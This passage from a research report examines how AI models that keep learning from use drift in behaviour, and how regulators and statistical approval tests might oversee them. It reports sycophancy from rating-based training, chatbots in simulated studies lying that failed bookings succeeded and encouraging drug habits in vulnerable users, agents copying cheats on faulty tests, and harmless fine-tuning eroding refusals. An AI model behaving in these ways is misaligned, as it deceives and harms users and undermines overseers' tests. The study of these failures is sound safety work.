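A score of 1 would mean complete agreement, so the two versions differ noticeably despite having the same accuracy. This method can detect narrow changes that broad scores miss, but the result depends heavily on the questions. For example, a test of history and law would not show that a model had become better at hacking. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor broad ability scores because covering everything a general-purpose model can do would take an impractical number of questions.

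Both methods also need a threshold. The researchers do not propose one, because they consider it mainly a policy choice. Testing every version would be expensive, especially if a model changed every day.

#### Estimating change from training effort

A developer could avoid some of that testing by using an indirect measure, such as the money, computation or data that went into a modification. These are easier to measure and often known in advance. The Commission's one-third test is one such measure.

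The difficulty is that the same amount of computation can change a model's behavior a little or a lot. Training a small adapter takes much less computation than retraining all of a model's weights, but it can still change how the model behaves. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so a developer could weaken a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. Storing the weights less precisely can also change a model's behavior, and it takes hardly any computation and no new data.

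Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that regulators need experiments to find out which measures work. For each common method of modification, researchers would vary the amount of data or computation, apply the method to several models, and see how well that amount predicted the change in behavior. If the prediction was good enough, regulators could set a limit on training effort that corresponded to a limit on change in behavior. Without such experiments, a figure like one third is largely a guess about how much change a given amount of training causes.

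They also considered whether a developer could work out before release the most that a given amount of later training could change its model, and plan its compliance around that limit. This could suit a model that learns from users, but they knew of no technique for it and doubted one would arrive soon.

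## How does learning from users alter an AI system's behaviour?

Learning from users makes an AI system better at whatever the feedback rewards, which may not be what the developer intended or what users need. A chatbot that trains on users' approval can learn to flatter them. Training on harmless conversations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a system that learns from the results of its own decisions can magnify a small error. All of these effects can occur without an attacker, and some can occur without any change to the model's weights.

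### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

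OpenAI had trained the new version with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

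GPT-4o became sycophantic through a versioned update, not by learning during live conversations. The update went through OpenAI's usual release checks. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had probably contributed to the problem.

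OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior. Its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI recovered quickly because it knew which earlier version to restore. If it had released new weights every five hours, as Cursor does at its fastest, it would have gone through about 19 versions in those four days and had to find out in which one the flattery began.

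### What models learn from users' reactions

Meta ran an experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback better than the GPT-4o incident does. Users of its chatbot could add a heart to a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward when they trained the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

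| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes to people who were still talking, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, like Composer's invalid tool calls. People rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, and the heart-predicting model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The separate safety reward had to counteract those low scores.

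Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm and used simulated users to avoid exposing real ones. They took a small safety-trained model, had other language models play the users and rate its replies, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

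The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes but began to avoid bad ratings in a subtler way, by talking users out of their trips. For example, it raised doubts about the weather.

In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward a chatbot for encouraging the harmful habit. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

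Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Even if a model went from never harming the 2% of users to always harming them, its average rate of harmful replies across all users would rise by only 2 percentage points. A test that included no such users would show no rise. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in this setting, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

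These results depend on how the simulated users behave, and a language model playing a user may reward things that few real people would. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users if such a group exists, but not how large that group is among real users.

User feedback is only one cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes mainly from earlier stages of training, when a model learns from general text and from example answers the developer selected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models. Models trained only on general text rarely gave up a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so to some degree. The two papers' findings on general text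 seem to conflict, perhaps because they measure different kinds of sycophancy.

A developer can also cause the problem by training for a friendly tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. A locked model that never trains on user ratings can therefore still flatter users, though the evidence from OpenAI and Meta suggests that training on ratings can make the flattery worse.

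### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse to answer harmful questions, such as how to rob a bank. Later training can weaken these refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave two models further training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after this training. The share of replies with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Llama 2.

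Retraining newer open models on only harmless data can also make them comply with more harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 versions of eight models retrained this way. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

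Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on math problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. One model began to plan a bank robbery on request after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on math problems. Records of everyday chatbot use probably resemble the general instructions more than the math problems, although Cao and colleagues did not test such records.

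The results also varied by chance. When the researchers repeated the same training on the same model, changing only the random seed (which sets the random choices made during training), compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. A provider that exactly repeats an approved training procedure with the same kind of data can therefore get a less safe model than it did the first time.

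The damage can also happen quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had refused almost every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on just 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so someone who tested only general ability might have missed how much less safe the models had become.

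The retrained models still seem to recognize harmful requests. Cao and colleagues measured internal activity as the models read each request, and could use it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 versions. But the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it had weakened. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and found that training on a few examples of proper refusals could restore the behavior. Once someone notices the problem, it is easier to repair than if the models had lost the distinction altogether.

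Neither 2026 study tested the leading commercial models, whose developers can include refusal examples in every update. The results show what can happen without such precautions.

Models that generate their own training data can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had set themselves. Safety declined gradually throughout.

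### When a system's decisions become its data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find, but they can only find crimes where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that learns only from these discoveries. The paper proves that if patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, the software eventually sends every patrol to B.

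In a simplified version, the police make 1,000 patrols a month, divided equally between A and B at first. The software then divides each month's patrols in proportion to the crimes that officers recorded the month before. In the first month, officers record 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so the software sends 55/105, or 52.4%, of the next month's patrols to B.

That is the right share, if the goal is to match patrols to crime. But next month, B has more crime per patrol and also more patrols. Officers record about 47.6 crimes in A and 57.6 in B, and B's share rises to 54.8%. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 with every update, so after n updates B's share is

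1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ).

| Updates | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 25 | 92% |
| 50 | 99% |

The crime rates never change, and every record is accurate. A test after the first update would even have found the allocation perfect.

Accounting for how the data were collected fixes the problem. If the software divides the crimes found in each district by the number of patrols there, it gets rates of 10% and 11% every month, and B's share stays at 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues get a similar result by discarding more of the records from heavily patrolled districts.

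The researchers also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of actual drug use. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The correction worked in both cases, but the researchers assumed that police discoveries and residents' reports reflect the true crime rates, which is often false.

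*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of Baltimore, where patrols were spread less evenly across neighborhoods after about a year than on the first day. FRA, the EU's fundamental-rights agency, recommends that organizations assess such algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards. The AI Act addresses the same danger by requiring control of feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

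Language models can also enter a feedback loop when developers train them on earlier models' output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that training on models' own answers reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4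 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

Mentions of goblins are easy to count and mostly harmless. A slight bias in medical advice could spread through training data in the same way but would be much harder to spot.

### Changed behavior with the same weights

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task the agent could not complete. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

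In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labeled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the models had fixed weights.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents who saw it from cheating too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

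Small changes to the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the context. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect. The effect might last much longer if a developer trained a model on the accepted code, which Vaid did not test.

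Most of the experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results provide little evidence about how often cheating starts in real teams. But they show that testing an agent alone can be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team.

An agent's own memory can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems and store the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. They also describe a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds customers haven't asked for, because its memory links refunds with good ratings.

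### What learning from use does well

The same methods can correct mistakes. Users of Cursor's Composer kept more of its code after real-time training, and the bank-task agent solved more problems when it could store corrections. Meta's heart-predicting model judged facts poorly, but its scores correlated closely (0.95) with the number of hearts that new versions of the chatbot received. A company could use such a model to detect releases that users will dislike, without using its scores to train the chatbot.

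Slow updates have drawbacks too. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after it had started training GPT-5.5, so that model inherited the habit and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction in its coding tool. More frequent training might have removed it sooner.

Learning can also keep a system suited to the people it serves. In the earlier hospital example, the locked model's accuracy fell to 82.5% as the patients aged. If retraining on local cases raised its accuracy for older patients from 70% to 80% and left younger patients' results unchanged, overall accuracy would rise to 87.5%. To supply new facts, such as the name of a new president, giving the model current documents is often enough, and documents are easier to check and remove than a change to its weights.

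How much a system gains from feedback depends largely on whether the feedback measures what people want. A biopsy is better evidence about a diagnosis than a patient's thumbs-up. In the booking experiment, users rated the chatbot before they could find out they had no ticket. If they had rated it at the airport, they would have rated the lie badly. But waiting for better feedback slows learning, and it doesn't always help, because someone whose drug habit a chatbot has encouraged may still rate it highly a year later.

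## Can tests agreed in advance keep an updating model safe?

Tests agreed in advance can limit how much worse an updating model gets, if the developer compares every version with a fixed reference, limits the total chance of approving a harmful update, and tests on fresh cases from the population the model serves. They guarantee much less if the model changes faster than anyone can find out whether its predictions were right.

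The FDA asks device makers to compare each new version with the original as well as the latest one, because small losses add up. If a diagnostic model is right for 90% of patients, and a rule allows each update to be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the version before, ten updates can lower accuracy to 80% while passing every test. If the rule compares each version with the original instead, no version that meets it can fall below 89%, however many updates there are.

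Chance adds a second problem. A test uses a limited number of patients, so a harmful update sometimes passes by luck. Suppose that happens 5% of the time, and the developer submits twenty harmful updates, each tested on different patients. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If only two of the twenty were harmful, the chance would be about 10%. But nobody knows in advance how many will be harmful, and a model that updates every night has 365 opportunities a year for a harmful update.

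### Failing to find harm

A lenient rule lets a developer release an update unless the test finds clear evidence of harm. A strict rule, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, allows release only if the test finds clear evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. If an update lowers a score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points, and the test's estimate has a standard error of 10 points, the developer would release it 56% of the time under the lenient rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the strict one. The lenient rule also gives developers an incentive to run smaller tests, because these are less likely to find clear evidence of harm.

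The gap between the two rules was even wider when Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that affected 32 groups of cases and did slightly more harm than allowed in one of them. With 512 test cases per group, the lenient rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule released it in 2.6%. With a single group, the lenient rule had released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials. It did worse with 32 groups because it required stronger evidence of harm in each group to avoid false alarms.

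In experiments on a public dataset of digits, the strict rule kept the old model every time, even when further training had raised average accuracy, because there were too few test cases to prove that the new model was safe.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline in quality that can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested whether automatically approving model updates would have the same effect.

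They simulated models that classify patients as sick or healthy, and judged them on sensitivity and specificity. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and gained on at least one. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

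| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | Model becomes useless | 0.711 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

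Comparing each update only with its predecessor led to bio-creep. Comparing it only with the original prevented that, but with mixed proposals the model lost much of what it had gained, because an update could be far worse than the version it replaced and still beat the original. Requiring updates to perform at least as well as the original therefore protects patients from getting a worse model than the one the regulator approved, but doesn't preserve later improvements.

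The last two policies compare each proposal with every version approved so far. The first allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of this allowance, equal to its chance of approving a bad update, and the policy gets that part back once the test leaves the window. Feng and colleagues prove that the limit holds by showing that the average number of bad approvals cannot exceed the sum of these chances. The second policy also increases the allowance when a new version proves clearly better than an earlier benchmark, so a developer with real improvements can test more of them.

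The limit applies to each window, so ten windows could still contain two bad approvals on average. Limiting bad approvals also delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 0.790 under a policy that approved everything and 0.753 under one that limited bad approvals. Feng and colleagues doubted that a fully automatic policy could both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

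The proofs also assume that the patient population and the data stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, the policy that limited bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a policy of never updating. This is a problem because changing conditions are a main reason to update a model.

### A lifetime limit on errors

A developer can limit the chance of ever approving a harmful update by making each test stricter than the last. For a lifetime limit of 5%, the allowed chance of error for update number r could be

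0.05 × 6 / (π²r²).

This gives 3.04% for the first update, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. The allowances add up to 5% over an unlimited number of updates. Stricter tests need more cases, but the number grows slowly. To have the same chance of approving a good update as an ordinary 5% test, the tenth test needs about three times as many cases, and the 365th needs between five and six times as many.

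Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, used a schedule of this kind for two AI agents that analyze data. One decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance as a reference product does, and the other decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed a change to the agent. Each agent was supposed to wrongly approve a product or feature at most 5% of the time. Without checks, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the app agent. With checks, no released version exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with an ideal choice of updates.

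In one run, Claude proposed looking at the shopping data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the check rejected this, Claude wrote a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence, and the final version met the target.

Unlike most developers, Sun and colleagues could simulate as many new test cases as they needed and knew the right answer to each. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of case they simulated, though it held up fairly well elsewhere. The drug agent's error rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios and never exceeded 5.8%.

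Each version also has to stay frozen from its test until the next version replaces it. If an agent learns from each study, its developer must keep its memory fixed during that time. A model that updates after every interaction cannot meet this condition, because its first interaction after the test changes the version that passed.

For models that do have versions, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to test updates with fewer expert labels. If two versions give the same diagnosis for a patient, they are both right or both wrong. So if they disagree on 0.5% of patients, we know without the true diagnoses that accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. When versions disagree more often, experts need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In replays of several hundred model updates, this took a median of 327 expert labels instead of 2,906, and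 56% of harmless updates needed none.

Balachandran also spreads one error limit over an unlimited series of updates, and argues that this rules out bio-creep. The limit does restrict wrong verdicts, but a correct verdict can still allow an update that is slightly worse than the previous version, and these small losses can add up over ten updates. A developer needs both an error limit across all updates and a fixed reference to compare each update against.

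The guarantee also depends on how the developer picks cases for experts to check. If cases are picked because users complained about the answers, the sample contains too many failures and the guarantee no longer holds. The developer can still use complaints to spot problems, but not as a substitute for a sample chosen before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Reusing the same test cases

Labeled medical cases are scarce, so developers are tempted to test many updates on the same set. They learn something about that set from each result and can end up fitting the model to it. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a version that copies a good model's answers on the test cases and gives the wrong answer everywhere else would still pass the test.

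In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Ordinary tests, each with a 10% error rate, approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one), but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

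The first step of the remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, because an exact score would reveal more about the test cases. Even pass-or-fail results can guide the next attempt, so the method has to allow for every possible sequence of results. Fifteen updates give 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error limit equally among them would leave about 0.0003% for each, so strict a limit that few good updates would pass.

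Feng and colleagues therefore transfer an update's share of the error limit to later tests when it passes. Developers can also describe in advance how they expect to update the model, which makes the test more powerful if they mostly follow that plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, dividing the error limit equally led to two approved updates on average, compared with 5.5 under the best new method. The new methods kept the chance of approving any worse model within 10%. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA, but the paper does not state the agency's position.

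### Regret and online recalibration

Online learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't depend on approving versions. It limits regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

regret = (learner's total loss) − (best fixed model's total loss).

If loss is the number of wrong diagnoses, and the learner makes 110 over 1,000 patients when the best fixed model would have made 100, the regret is 10, or 0.01 per patient. A low-regret guarantee means that the regret per patient gets close to zero as the number of patients grows.

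Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to medicine in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. Their method can leave the original model locked and learn only a small correction to its output, which it updates after each patient's outcome arrives. If the model predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients but only 10% of them become ill, the correction gradually lowers such predictions.

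Regret can be measured in two ways. Type I regret is the average extra loss from using the updated model instead of keeping the original, and counts as zero if updating helped. Type II regret compares the updating method with the best series of corrections anyone could have chosen in hindsight. Updating faster usually lowers Type II regret but raises Type I regret.

Leaving out constant factors, the limit on Type I regret for their simpler method is

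(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d),

where T is the number of patients and d is the number of adjustable values in the correction. With two adjustable values, the limit is about 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. With 36 values, it is still 0.19 after 500. The unit is log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most, and the locked model's average log loss in the first simulation was 0.58. The guarantee is therefore useful for a small correction but becomes weak as the number of adjustable values grows.

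Unlike the rules for bio-creep, this guarantee holds however the patient population changes. The method also worked well on records of 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, where the task was to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. As diagnoses became rarer, the locked model's risk estimates drifted away from the true rates. The simpler correction method reduced an index of this error from 1.53 to 0.69, and one designed for changing conditions reduced it to 0.45.

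### What low regret leaves out

An updating model can have a lower average error rate than a locked model and still do much worse on some days. Suppose a locked model gets 10.5% of diagnoses wrong every day for 1,000 days, while an updating model gets 10% wrong on 990 days and 50% wrong on the other ten. The updating model's average is 10.4%, so it has no regret compared with the locked model. Feng and colleagues warn that their method can do worse than the original model at particular times, especially early on or after a bad update to the underlying model.

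The overall error rate can also hide harm to a group. Suppose a locked model misdiagnoses 10% of patients in each of two groups. Updating lowers the error rate to 6% for the larger group, which makes up 80% of patients, and raises it to 22% for the smaller one. The overall rate falls to 9.2%, but the smaller group gets more than twice as many wrong diagnoses as before.

To guarantee low regret for a group, Feng and colleagues would have to run a separate copy of their method on that group's data. More complex algorithms can handle people who belong to several groups at once, as *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) shows for predictions of a numerical outcome. But the groups have to be named in advance, and small ones provide little data. For one algorithm in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), the limit on a group's average regret is proportional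 to the number of groups divided by the fourth root of the group's size. With ten groups of 10,000 people each, that ratio is 10 / 10 = 1 before other factors. If the worst possible loss is also 1, such a limit guarantees almost nothing.

Low regret also doesn't mean low error if every available model is bad. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this by letting the system decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If declining counts as 0.2 of an error, the system's average loss can stay below roughly 0.2 even when all the proposed models are poor. This approach requires labeled cases at every step, a limit on how much conditions change between steps, and someone to handle the patients for whom the system declines.

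Regret can also be misleading when a model influences its own data, because the best fixed model "in hindsight" is scored on the cases the learner saw. In the predictive policing example, a fixed model would have sent patrols elsewhere and produced different records, so low regret on the existing records would not show that the software had chosen well.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

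Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of patients with confirmed diagnoses it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,500.

Detecting a fall of only 1 point would take about 5,700 confirmed diagnoses. A hospital that confirms 50 diagnoses a day would need a month to collect 1,500. If each diagnosis takes three weeks to confirm, the hospital would have its result after about seven weeks. By then, a model that updates every night would have changed about 50 times, and one that updates every five hours about 245 times.

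Combining a month's results also averages over different versions of the model. If 29 nightly versions diagnose 90% of patients correctly and one diagnoses only 70% correctly, accuracy for the month is 89.3%. The hospital would probably not notice the bad version, even though it gave 15 wrong diagnoses in a day instead of the usual five.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the effect of late labels with a model that predicts mental-health outcomes. When labels arrived immediately, an alarm went off soon after performance began to fall. The alarm lagged by several steps when labels were a week late, and never went off when they were a month late. The simulation lasted only 20 steps, and a month's delay took up 18 of them, so a longer one might have caught the decline, but patients would still have had the worse model until then.

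Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks every day and acts on the first alarming result will get too many false alarms. "Anytime-valid" methods keep the total chance of a false alarm within a limit however often someone checks, but they usually need more cases.

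Another option is to monitor without labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a way to do this for a model that keeps updating, using the model's own uncertainty as a sign of errors. This can give an earlier warning, but it could miss a model that stays confident as its updates make it worse.

Official reporting is a poor backup for catching a model's slow decline. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration because such deterioration isn't a reportable event.

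### Why language models are harder

Most of these guarantees can work for a single diagnosis, because patients either have the disease or don't, and a doctor can eventually find out. An open-ended chatbot meets fewer of the conditions:

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Difficulty for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No version is much worse than the original | Fresh, correctly labeled cases; a stable population; a frozen version | Most answers have no agreed score, and users keep finding new tasks |
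| A small chance of ever approving a harmful update | The same, plus a lifetime error limit | Tests cover only the harms someone thought of |
| Low average regret | A known outcome for each prediction; few adjustable values | Outcomes are rarely known, and there are billions of weights |
| Protection for each group | Groups named in advance, with enough cases in each | There are too many combinations of users and topics to list |

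When a model has billions of adjustable weights and far fewer labeled outcomes, the formula for Type I regret gives a limit of about 1. That is more than the locked model's average loss in the medical simulation, so an updating model could get much worse without exceeding the limit. Training only a small adapter helps only somewhat, because even an adapter can have a million weights.

Balachandran's shortcut also fails for chatbots. Two versions of a diagnostic model agree on most patients, but two versions of a chatbot rarely write identical answers, so nearly every case counts as a disagreement. Someone then has to judge which answer is better, and Balachandran's theory doesn't cover open-ended text that has to be judged. If another AI model does the judging, the guarantee can at most cover that model's judgments.

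Testing more kinds of behavior makes it harder for safe updates to pass. Suppose a developer tests 32 kinds separately, and a safe update has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is only about 3% (0.9³²). The developer can use many more cases per test so that safe updates fail less often, or test fewer behaviors and risk missing a harm. In one such harm, a chatbot learned to encourage the bad habits of 2% of simulated users.

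*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a test for accepting or rejecting model updates, but its bound applies to the acceptance procedure across a population of tasks, not to any one deployed model. A developer could truthfully report that such a procedure rarely approves bad updates while running a model that received one.

A developer can make a stronger promise about a narrow behavior. It could promise, for example, that a chatbot will refuse at least 99% of a defined class of harmful requests, as judged by human graders using new requests for each version. This resembles a diagnosis in form because each answer either is a refusal or isn't, and the same statistics apply. But the promise covers only that class of requests, and it lapses if the weights change again without a new test.

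## Which oversight requirements fail when a model updates online, and what could replace them?

Requirements that rely on one test result staying valid for months fail when a model updates online. Online updating has much less effect on requirements that concern what a system did, such as logging, incident reporting and liability. Regulators can keep most of the others if each set of weights stays in use long enough for someone to test, save and identify it.

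A hypothetical vendor sells a model that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices. The vendor releases a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, matching Cursor's fastest pace for its coding model. Every employer that uses the tool gets the same weights.

### Eight requirements for one hiring model

| Requirement | What it assumes | With a new checkpoint every five hours |
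|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | The tested model is the one people will use | Weakens: quick automatic tests still work, but long expert evaluations can't keep up |
| Third-party certificate | The certified model stays in use | Fails, unless the certificate covers the updating process |
| Yearly bias audit | Results for past applicants describe the current tool | Weakens: an average over many checkpoints can hide a recent change |
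| Technical documentation | A description stays true until the next revision | Weakens: the purpose and training method stay accurate, but the performance figures don't |
| Version identification | One name refers to one set of weights | Survives if every checkpoint has its own identifier |
| Incident reconstruction | Investigators can run the model that made the decision | Survives if the vendor saves every checkpoint and logs which one it used |
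| Instructions for human overseers | What people have learned about the tool is still true | Weakens, often without anyone noticing |
| Deletion of personal data | Someone can find the data and delete them | Fails for the weights, survives for stored records |

The vendor can run an automatic test before each release, as Cursor does. But it would release another 134 checkpoints during a four-week expert evaluation, so the experts' report would describe a model that employers had stopped using almost a month earlier. The vendor could freeze the model during the evaluation, but the model would then miss four weeks of learning.

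A certificate from an outside body has the same weakness, and employers rely on certificates for longer. The certifier could instead examine the updating process, including the training data, the tests each checkpoint must pass and who can stop a release. An employer would then know the vendor had a sound procedure, but no outsider would have tested the checkpoint now ranking the employer's applicants.

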